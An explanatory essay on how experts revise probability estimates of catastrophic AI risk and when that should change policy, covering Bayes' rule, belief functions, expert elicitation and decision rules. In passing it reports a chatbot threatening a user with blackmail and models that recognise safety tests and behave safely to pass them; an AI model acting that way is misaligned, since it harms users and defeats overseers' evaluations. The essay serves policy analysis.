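# How experts and policymakers revise their views of catastrophic AI risk, and when that changes policy

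## The risks that compete and what it means to revise an estimate

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Some researchers ask about the death of a tenth of humanity, others only about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's probability for existential catastrophe is informally called P(doom). Estimates differ enormously. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptical forecasters gave 0.001 and concerned ones 0.25. People revise these estimates, and governments revise their AI policies, but it is far from obvious that changed estimates drive changed policies, partly because officials always have other dangers to deal with.

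### The dangers that officials weigh

Loss of control is the danger behind most talk of extinction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it. The systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. Experts disagree about all three, and the disagreements compound. Someone who gives each condition a 63% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, arrives at 25% for the set. Someone who gives each a 10% chance arrives at one in a thousand. (Both sums treat the three conditions as sufficient,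 which they may not be.)

Misuse occurs when people use AI to cause harm, even if the system works as designed. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Accidents happen without anyone intending harm. A system may invent a fact or write faulty code, and an AI agent, which acts with little supervision, may do the damage before anyone can step in. Bengio and colleagues add that a handful of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect several sectors at once.

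Other risks depend on who controls the technology. In an interview with *Transformer*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, worries that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and that politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power against opponents. He thinks the subject gets too little attention. Many governments worry more that a rival state could take the lead in AI and use it for military or economic leverage. As Bengio and colleagues observe, a country that thinks its competitors are skipping safety measures has a reason to skip them too.

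Delay also causes harm. People already use AI in medicine, research and education, and if a restriction delays a useful drug by two years, some patients will die waiting for it.

These risks compete because a policy that lowers one may raise another. A pause in development lowers the risk of losing control, at least for a while, but it also postpones the benefits and may let a state that does not pause take the lead. Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall the weights afterwards and users can remove the safeguards. Confining advanced AI to a few licensed companies makes misuse easier to police but concentrates power in those companies. So a person's position on almost any AI policy depends on several estimates, including P(doom).

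### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

*Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, by the statistician David Spiegelhalter in Scientific American, describes a coin demonstration that helps show what sort of number P(doom) is. Before flipping a coin, Spiegelhalter asks people for the probability of heads, and they readily say 50–50. He then flips it, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat 50–50. The coin has already landed, so nothing random remains and the second answer expresses only their ignorance. Sometimes Spiegelhalter uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on trusting him.

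Risk analysts call randomness "aleatoric" uncertainty and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty. Information can remove only the epistemic kind. Looking at both sides of the coin would have exposed the trick, but it wouldn't show how a fair toss will land.

Uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives several reasons: there is little historical record to count from, companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, and the models are produced by automated training, so even their developers have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Lohn agrees, and proposes supplementing probability with belief functions, which score the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. P(doom) can therefore change a lot while the danger stays the same, much as the probability of heads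 jumps to 0 or 1 when Spiegelhalter lifts his hand from a coin he has already flipped.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. AI policy involves all three problems. Researchers dispute whether training tends to produce systems with dangerous goals, they attach very different probabilities to each step, and there is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of extinction against a large chance of faster cures. Under such uncertainty, according to Integration and Implementation Insights (2017), people can list plausible futures without being able to rank them by likelihood or importance.

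Taken strictly, that would mean nobody can answer the question P(doom) is meant to answer. But Spiegelhalter argues that, outside a few special cases such as dice and roulette wheels, probabilities are judgements rather than estimates of some true quantity in the world, and that people can still make these judgements well or badly. One sign of making them well is revising them consistently.

### Bayes' rule, and why the same evidence moves people differently

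Bayes' rule is the standard account of consistent revision. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

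The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 5 means the evidence is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to revise the estimate, however alarming it looks.

Someone who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises those odds to 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and the same evidence raises them to 5 to 4, which is a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. The two agree about the strength of the evidence, but only the second now thinks catastrophe more likely than not.

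| Estimate before | After evidence with ratio 1/5 | After evidence with ratio 1 | After evidence with ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 20% | 56% |

The same rule applies to reassuring evidence. A ratio of 1/5 brings the person at 20% down to 4.8%, about where alarming evidence took the person at 1%. A small shift in percentage points therefore doesn't show that someone has a closed mind. The person at 1% would need three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 5, to reach the 56% that the person at 20% reached with one. As long as the two agree on every ratio, the odds of the person who started at 20% stay about 25 times the other's, although their percentages converge if the evidence becomes overwhelming in either direction.

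In practice people seldom agree on the likelihood ratio. Where scientists know how often a test gives false alarms, as with many medical tests, they can calculate it, and any remaining disagreement must come from their starting estimates. Nobody has such figures for AI catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and exposure, and they leave open whether such episodes foreshadow worse, which is a question about the likelihood ratio. Imagine three researchers who all start at 10% and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first thinks such threats are five times as probable if AI is on course to escape control than if it isn't, and moves to 36%. The second thinks a chatbot trained on human writing would produce an occasional threat in either case, sets the ratio at 1 and stays at 10%. The third thinks an embarrassing early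 failure prompts companies to fix the problem, and moves below 10%.

Their disagreement is about background assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates the role of such assumptions with medical tests, whose results bear on a diagnosis only through further claims about how each disorder affects what the test measures. For AI, the equivalent claims are about how behaviour in a laboratory carries over to the world, and they can undermine reassuring evidence as easily as alarming evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. A pass then lowers a 20% estimate that the model is dangerous to under 3%. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a dangerous model notices the test, behaves safely and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the same estimate only to 19%.

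Whether models behave differently under test is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. People who haven't settled it can sometimes still agree on a range for the likelihood ratio. A researcher who starts at 10% and can say only that the ratio is between 1 and 5 should end up between 10% and 36%, a wide range that still rules out some estimates.

### Four things that can change

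"Changing one's mind about AI risk" can mean at least four things: revising an estimate, becoming more or less confident in it, ranking AI differently against other dangers, or supporting a different policy. Suppose a government adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% but has little confidence in that number. The adviser ranks AI second, behind a pandemic, and favours voluntary safety testing because compulsory tests would delay every new model by six months.

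A worrying experiment might lead the adviser to raise their estimate from 5% to 8%. If the adviser is as unsure of the new number as of the old one, the pandemic still looks worse and six months still looks too long.

A person can become more confident in an estimate without changing it. The adviser might spend a year reading arguments on both sides, find that they roughly cancel, and still estimate 5%, but hold that estimate much more firmly. If someone draws balls from an urn, three red balls in four draws and 750 in 1,000 both suggest that about 75% of the balls are red. But if the next ten draws are all black, the share of red draws falls to 21% in the first case and only to 74% in the second. A survey that asks only for a percentage would miss the change in the adviser's confidence.

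AI's place in the ranking can change even when the adviser's view of AI does not. If a new vaccine makes a pandemic less threatening, for example, AI can move up to first place. Rankings also depend on severity. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks by both likelihood and impact, so a revised estimate of the damage can reorder the list even if no probability changes.

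Finally, engineers might shorten the test from six months to two weeks. The adviser would then support making it compulsory because it takes less time, even though the adviser's estimate, confidence and ranking have not changed.

An estimate can also fall a long way without changing policy. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Anyone who accepts that limit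 will want action whether the estimated risk is 20% or 1%. The principle helps less when every option could lead to disaster, for instance if slowing down carries a small chance of catastrophe because a hostile rival gains the lead. Deciding how much risk to tolerate is separate from estimating how much there is, and Touzet and colleagues leave that decision to democratic deliberation.

No single kind of evidence captures all four changes. Formal theory can show how far a consistent person should move, but not how far anyone did. Structured debates between people who disagree come closest to separating starting estimates from likelihood ratios, because the organisers can record numbers before and after an argument and ask each side for its cruxes. Repeated surveys track estimates over the years, but a falling median may only reflect a change in who replied, unless the same people answer each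 time. When experimenters vary the wording of a question and hold the facts constant, any shift is a framing effect, and its size indicates how cautiously to interpret small movements elsewhere.

Studies of officials mostly record policy positions, and a legislator can vote for a bill without having estimated a probability. When a researcher or government changes course, the public record shows when it happened, so evidence that appeared only after a policy changed can be ruled out as the cause. Motive is much harder to establish, because a minister may reverse a policy after an election, a lawsuit or a rival's announcement without changing their estimate of the risk.

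## Theory: describing ignorance about a catastrophe

Two advisers can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, one after studying a lot of mostly reassuring evidence and the other after finding almost no evidence. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that confusion between these kinds of estimate explains some of the disagreement over P(doom), and proposes that experts report their ignorance as a separate number. Critics think that probabilities can express ignorance well enough if experts are asked for them carefully.

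Even if everyone agreed on a definition of "doom", a policymaker couldn't tell from an adviser's estimate of its probability how much the adviser knows, because people have no standard method for arriving at the number (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).

### Three questions about one die

Lohn uses a six-sided die to separate three questions that sound alike. A player is about to roll the die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

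- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so a player who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones will answer 1/3.
- How certain can the player be, on the evidence, that a star will come up? Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the answer is 1/6.
- How plausible is a star? Only two sides are definitely blank, and all the others could have stars, so the answer is 4/6.

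The 1/6 is the player's "belief" in a star, which here means the strength of the evidence for it. The 4/6 is its "plausibility", which is 1 minus the belief that a star will not come up. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) explains that the theory's main innovation is to let an analyst assign weight to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members. The player puts 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and the other 3/6 on "star or blank", which expresses ignorance about half the die.

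For AI, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The weights add up to 1, and the two measures can be calculated directly from them.

belief in catastrophe = C

plausibility of catastrophe = C + I = 1 − N

Belief in a claim and belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has a belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt but 0 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. The remaining 0.2 is committed to neither, so the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

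Much of the evidence about AI is similarly indirect. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency is usable, but its relevance to a real war depends on unknowns such as how far leaders would defer to AI.

### One probability, several meanings

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and takes C/(C + N). For the die, this gives (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3 as before. Two experts could both give a probability of 0.25 but have very different triplets. One has [0.25, 0.75, 0] and claims to know everything relevant, most of it reassuring, so the plausibility of catastrophe is also 0.25. The other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and hardly any evidence either way, so the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997.

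Lohn uses the same arithmetic to show that the concerned forecasters at 0.25 and the sceptical ones at 0.001, though 250 times apart, could hold exactly the same belief in catastrophe. The concerned group might have the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe, but the sceptics would think the case against it far stronger than the concerned group did. This is only a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, and the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs did differ.

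Lohn's formula deserves some suspicion, however. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] is only a quarter certain of catastrophe, but the formula returns a probability of 1 because the expert has no evidence against it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes another conversion, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions. His "pignistic" probability divides the ignorance equally between the outcomes. It gives 5/12 for the die, 0.625 for the expert with no contrary evidence, and 0.499, rather than Lohn's 0.25, for the expert whose triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Two groups 250 times apart can still share a belief under Smets's conversion, but they need different triplets to do it. Anyone who reconstructs a triplet from a published P(doom) must therefore guess both the expert's ignorance and how the expert converted it into a probability.

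### Combining two experts

Officials usually hear from several advisers and have to combine their views. Lohn imagines two experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. An analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If the experts have independent evidence, the analyst can then multiply each of A's weights by each of B's.

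| | B: catastrophe, 0.20 | B: no catastrophe, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| A: no catastrophe, 0.85 | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

The two conflicting cells add up to 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards that conflict and divides both agreements by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief and plausibility are both 0.042. Ronald Yager, a critic of this step, proposed moving the conflict into ignorance. This gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

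The two rules assume different reasons for expert disagreement. Dempster's rule suits cases where every source is reliable, because reliable sources cannot contradict each other and the analyst can therefore rule out the contradictions. Yager's rule suits cases where disagreement is a sign that at least one expert doesn't know enough. That seems more believable for AI catastrophe, but Yager's rule produces a wide range whose upper end exceeds both experts' figures.

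Dempster's rule gives 0.042, lower than either expert's figure, because when neither expert admits any ignorance it matches Bayes' rule with a starting estimate of 50%. From that starting point, an expert who says 15% is giving evidence against catastrophe, and a second expert at 20% adds to it. In odds, 15 to 85 multiplied by 20 to 80 comes to 3 to 68, or 4.2%. But if both experts started at 1% and each found separate evidence that raised the estimate, to 15% and 20%, the likelihood ratios are about 17 and 25. Someone who also starts at 1% and accepts both ratios should end up at about 81%. So the same two opinions can justify 4% or 81%, depending on where the experts began, and a P(doom) figure alone doesn't include that information.

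The analyst could also treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, with triplets of [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The experts' evidence then doesn't conflict, and both rules give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. The belief is the chance that at least one expert's evidence is reliable, 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Between these extremes, the analyst can discount the experts. If each is only 30% reliable, 70% of the weight moves to ignorance and the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. With so little weight left on definite answers, the experts barely conflict, and the two rules give nearly the same result.

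All of this assumes independent evidence. If five experts have read the same articles and all say 20%, with no ignorance, Dempster's rule would combine their estimates into about 0.1%, because it would count the same articles five times. For experts who differ in their reading of shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' weights (for two experts, the square root of the product) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives 20% for the five experts and [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] for the two discounted experts, which lies between their individual triplets.

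| What the analyst assumes about A and B | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Independent, remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Independent, remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Independent, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Independent, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
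| Shared evidence, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

### The case against belief functions

Lohn concedes that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that some of them lead to paradoxes. The best-known paradox, which Sentz and Ferson retell, comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each assigns the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule discards every other combination as conflict and raises belief in the tumour to 100%.

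The doctors are partly at fault, because each gave the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If an analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, belief in the tumour under Dempster's rule falls from 100% to about 1%. A method this sensitive to a 10% allowance for error needs careful handling, especially in a field where nobody can measure how reliable the experts are.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who helped make probability the standard tool for automated reasoning, has a more basic objection. Pearl (1990) argues in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when people usually want the probability that the claim is true. For example, an engineer deciding whether to replace a component wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty.

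Pearl shows the difference with a sandwich example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no clue, so he tosses a fair coin, guessing ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul reasons that he has a 50% chance of winning whatever the filling is. But his belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss proves that he will. If Mary tells him the filling, his belief rises to 50% whether she says ham or turkey, because one side of the coin would now guarantee the prize. Someone guided by belief would pay to learn the filling even though the answer doesn't change the chance of winning. Similarly, an official who tracked only belief in an AI catastrophe could commission a study knowing that every possible result would raise that belief.

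Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence. In the next sentence, Pearl adds that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use that richness and that simpler methods based on likelihoods rival them. Pearl suggests using belief functions to record what a witness or expert says, then converting the record into a likelihood ratio. For a triplet, the ratio is the plausibility of catastrophe divided by the plausibility of no catastrophe, or (C + I)/(N + I).

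This conversion changes how some of Lohn's results look. A belief of 0.32 with a plausibility of 1 is less alarming than it sounds, because it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.47, which would move someone from 10% to 14%. The two triplets that both stood for 0.25 also have different ratios. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] has a ratio of 1/3 and would bring a person at 10% down to 3.6%, while [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a ratio of almost exactly 1 and would leave that person at 10%.

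A published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether a measure of uncertainty must mean the same thing regardless of the process that produced it. Practitioners still use the theory. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, lists applications in risk analysis, defence, medicine and climate change.

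Officials also can't use plausibility to rank competing risks, because it rises whenever people know less. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate more aggressive action. But complete ignorance gives a plausibility of 1 to any claim, including the claim that restricting AI will cause a catastrophe by handing the lead to a reckless rival.

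### Ranges of probabilities

An adviser can also use imprecise probabilities, giving a range instead of a single number, such as a 1% to 20% chance of catastrophe. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains such ranges with coin tosses. An evaluator who puts the chance that a model gives inaccurate information between 25% and 50% thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses, and no more likely than getting heads in a single toss. The evaluator should also describe the knowledge behind the range and how strong it is.

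Sentz and Ferson treat belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability, so the gap between them resembles a range. Lohn warns that this reading can fail when an analyst combines conflicting sources. Pearl gives an example in which it fails without any conflict between experts. A court will find one of three prisoners guilty, each with a probability of 1/3. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer chooses. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty therefore lies anywhere between 0 and 1/2, depending on the jailer's habits. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, with belief and plausibility equal, so the result doesn't reflect the ignorance about how the jailer chooses.

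With imprecise probabilities, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the range, so the ignorance remains visible. If an adviser puts the risk at 1% to 20% and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the new range is 4.8% to 56%. It is wider in percentage points, which reflects the adviser's uncertainty but is awkward to present to a minister. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100% will stay there unless the evidence is conclusive. Pearl acknowledges that such ranges tend to be too broad to be very informative, though they do help identify gaps in knowledge.

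### Asking for probabilities properly

The mathematician Roger Cooke rejects the premise that ignorance calls for something other than probability. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, shares Spiegelhalter's view that a probability is a judgement, and holds that people can find their own by introspection. Choices can reveal it too. Someone who would rather have $10,000 if France wins the World Cup than $10,000 if the United States does must think France the more probable winner. (Lotteries work badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect, but they can work for events that would come before it.)

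Cooke objects that the ends of ranges are suspiciously exact. An expert who doesn't know whether the probability is nearer 10% or 50% could spread their uncertainty over the interval and report the average. There is also no principled way to combine different experts' intervals unless someone can tell good intervals from bad ones. On belief functions, Cooke counted terms in the proceedings of a leading conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. In 1985 "belief function" was the most common of the terms he tracked, and "Bayes" made up 26% of the total. By 2012 "Bayes" made up 97%. This shows which approach researchers at one conference came to favor, but popularity is weak evidence about which method suits a question with almost no data.

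Cooke's own remedy, structured expert judgment, tests the experts. Each gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should. In one information security study with ten calibration questions, the best expert's 90% ranges contained nine of the true answers and the worst expert's contained one. Researchers compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 62 studies from various fields, scoring both on calibration questions they had held back. Performance weighting did better in 45 of the studies. Earlier tests of this kind gave mixed results, and Cooke, who developed the method, disputes the design of some of them.

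The weights can matter a great deal. In a 2012 exercise on how much Greenland's ice would add to sea levels by 2100, the 95th percentile was about 80 centimetres with equal weights and about 30 with performance weights. Testing experts doesn't always make the worst case milder, though. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, revisit a 2018 exercise in which 22 glaciologists answered 16 calibration questions. Their combined judgments gave at least a 5% chance of a total rise of more than two metres by 2100, which was more than twice the upper value that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given in 2013.

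Touzet and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, though they agree with Lohn that ignorance dominates. In their calibrated elicitation, experts would estimate the steps of detailed scenarios and how those steps depend on each other. This looks most promising for steps that resemble questions with known answers, such as how much a new model helps a novice attacker. Its main weakness is that the calibration questions differ so much from the catastrophe. Glaciologists can practise on past measurements of ice, but an AI researcher who predicts next year's test scores well may have no special insight into whether humanity would lose control of a much more capable system. Belief functions have the same problem, and Lohn acknowledges that they might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

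### What to ask an adviser

Lohn would have policymakers ask an adviser for the probability of a catastrophe, which they can use in a calculation. They would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If an adviser who puts the probability at 25% rates the evidence at 0.001 for and 0.003 against, the question remains almost entirely open, and paying for research may make more sense than relying on the 25%. If the ratings are 0.25 and 0.75, the adviser is claiming to have no ignorance left, and the policymaker should ask how that can be.

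The answers should be numbers, because people interpret words for probability differently. The risk analyst Granger Morgan reports in slides for IRGC's *CRAG Symposium* (2018) that the highest probability people attached to "not likely" varied by more than five orders of magnitude, and that the ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" overlapped. A phrase like "fairly strong evidence" would probably be no clearer.

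With imprecise probabilities, a policymaker can ask an adviser for the lowest and highest figures they would defend, and what finding would move either end. An adviser who answers "1% to 30%, depending mostly on whether models behave differently when they know we are testing them" has identified a question that the government can investigate. With structured elicitation, the policymaker can also ask about the adviser's record, such as how many of the last twenty quantities for which they gave a 90% range fell inside it. About eighteen should have, so a count of ten would be a reason to widen the adviser's current range.

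When a policymaker has several advisers, it helps to know what each has read, because five estimates based on the same three papers deserve little more weight than one. Under Pearl's approach, the policymaker would ask each adviser how much more probable the adviser's evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The policymaker can apply that ratio to their own starting estimate, which they could not do with the adviser's P(doom).

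## Theory: when a changed estimate should change a policy

An adviser's revised P(doom) should change a policymaker's choice between two policies only if it crosses the tipping point, the probability at which the two policies are equally good. A small revision that crosses this point can reverse the decision, even though a much larger one that stays on the same side gives no reason to act differently.

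### A small model of delay

Suppose a government can let the development of advanced AI proceed or delay it by a year. An AI catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, and all other losses are measured relative to it. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development proceeds. Comparing the two options requires four more numbers.

- r is the fraction of the AI risk that delay removes. If r is 0.3, a risk of 10% falls to 7%.
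- q is the amount that delay adds to the probability of a rival danger, such as a hostile state taking the lead (in Washington, usually China).
- L is the size of that rival danger. If L is 0.25, it is a quarter as bad as the AI catastrophe.
- b is the benefit that people lose by waiting, for instance because medicines arrive later.

Delay is better when

r × p > q × L + b

and the tipping point is the value of p at which the two sides are equal, (q × L + b)/r. Take r = 0.3, L = 0.25 and b = 0.001, and compare a low-rivalry case, in which delay adds 2 percentage points to the chance of the rival danger, with a high-rivalry case, in which it adds 20. All these numbers are illustrative.

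| | Low rivalry (q = 0.02) | High rivalry (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay, q × L + b | 0.006 | 0.051 |
| Tipping point | 2% | 17% |
| Better choice at p = 20% | Delay | Delay |
| Better choice at p = 10% | Delay | Proceed |

An official whose P(doom) falls from 20% to 10% should keep supporting delay if rivalry is low, but should switch to proceeding if it is high. Two officials could therefore halve their estimates in response to the same argument and disagree about delay without either making a mistake.

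Views about the rival danger can matter as much as P(doom). An official whose P(doom) stays at 10% should switch from delaying to proceeding once they think delay raises the chance of the rival danger by more than about 12 percentage points.

An increase in P(doom) can even weaken the case for delay. A researcher might go from 10% to 20% after concluding that safety research isn't working. If that conclusion also lowers r from 0.3 to 0.1, the gain from an extra year, r × p, falls from 0.03 to 0.02.

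### Choosing without settling on a probability

The model so far requires a single value of p, which many officials won't have. An official who will say only that p lies between 0.12% and 20% can use minimax regret. Regret is the difference between how an option turned out and how the best option would have turned out. The official works out the largest regret each option could produce and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

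Regret from delaying is greatest if p turns out to be 0.12%, because the year of delay then achieved almost nothing, while regret from proceeding is greatest if p is 20%.

| | Largest regret from delaying | Largest regret from proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rivalry | 0.006 | 0.054 | Delay |
| High rivalry | 0.051 | 0.009 | Proceed |

The rule is less neutral than it looks. It doesn't require a judgment about how likely each value of p is, but in this model it always leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, here about 10%, as the estimate. The midpoint depends almost entirely on the upper end. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.12% to zero doesn't change the choice, while raising the top from 20% to 35% moves the midpoint to nearly 18% and reverses the choice in the high-rivalry case. Cooke's complaint that the ends of ranges are suspiciously exact is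 therefore a fairly serious objection here.

The official may not know q either. If q could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the largest regret is 0.051 from delaying and 0.054 from proceeding. Delaying is better by this measure, but the difference is too small to rely on.

### Policies that work in several futures

When the answer is that fragile, it may be better to look for a different policy. One way to do this is robust decision making, a method developed for deep uncertainty. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how analysts test candidate strategies against hundreds of plausible futures to find where each one fails. They can then repair the strategy and test it again. In the small model, a one-year delay fails mostly in futures where q is large. If the rival agreed to pause too, q might fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the tipping point would drop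 from 17% to 2%. People with very different P(doom)s could then support the same joint pause, provided they believed the rival would keep to it.

The usual alternative is to rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst of them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point to Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, so they worked poorly against COVID-19.

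British officials can now test AI policies against the five futures described in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The futures differ in AI's capabilities, who has access to it, security, adoption, effects on jobs, and cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, and security measures contain most harms |
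| Open Frontier | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide access, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | International standards and an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks while countries race |

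The scenarios leave out British government action so that a policy team can add its own proposals. Suppose a team wants to require the largest developers to test their models before release. In Augmented Growth, the rule would fit with international standards. In Open Frontier, many dangerous models might come from developers too small for the rule to cover, and in Take-Off, foreign companies might refuse to wait for the results. The team could keep the rule and add stronger cyber defences for Open Frontier and an agreement with other governments for Take-Off.

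The Government Office for Science deliberately assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, so people who disagree about P(doom) can use the same exercise. But to decide how much to spend on protection against Take-Off, a minister also needs either probabilities or a decision rule.

Mengesha and colleagues tried several decision rules in a pilot study. They rated 13 government capabilities, such as mobilising institutions or shutting down a deployed model, against scenarios of lost control, concentrated power, and biological and cyber attacks. One rule favoured capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another counted only those with no substitute in the worst cases. Most of the rules ranked mobilising institutions and joint international action at or near the top. The exception, a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop a crisis, ranked containing a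 deployed system first. The team rated each capability at most twice and considers the ranking tentative. If larger studies produce similar rankings, though, governments could start some preparations before settling on a P(doom) estimate or an attitude to risk.

### If-then commitments

A government or company can also decide in advance how it will respond to new evidence. In an if-then commitment, it names a warning sign, such as a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, and the action it will take if the sign appears, such as withholding the model until safeguards are in place. It can make this commitment without predicting when the sign will appear.

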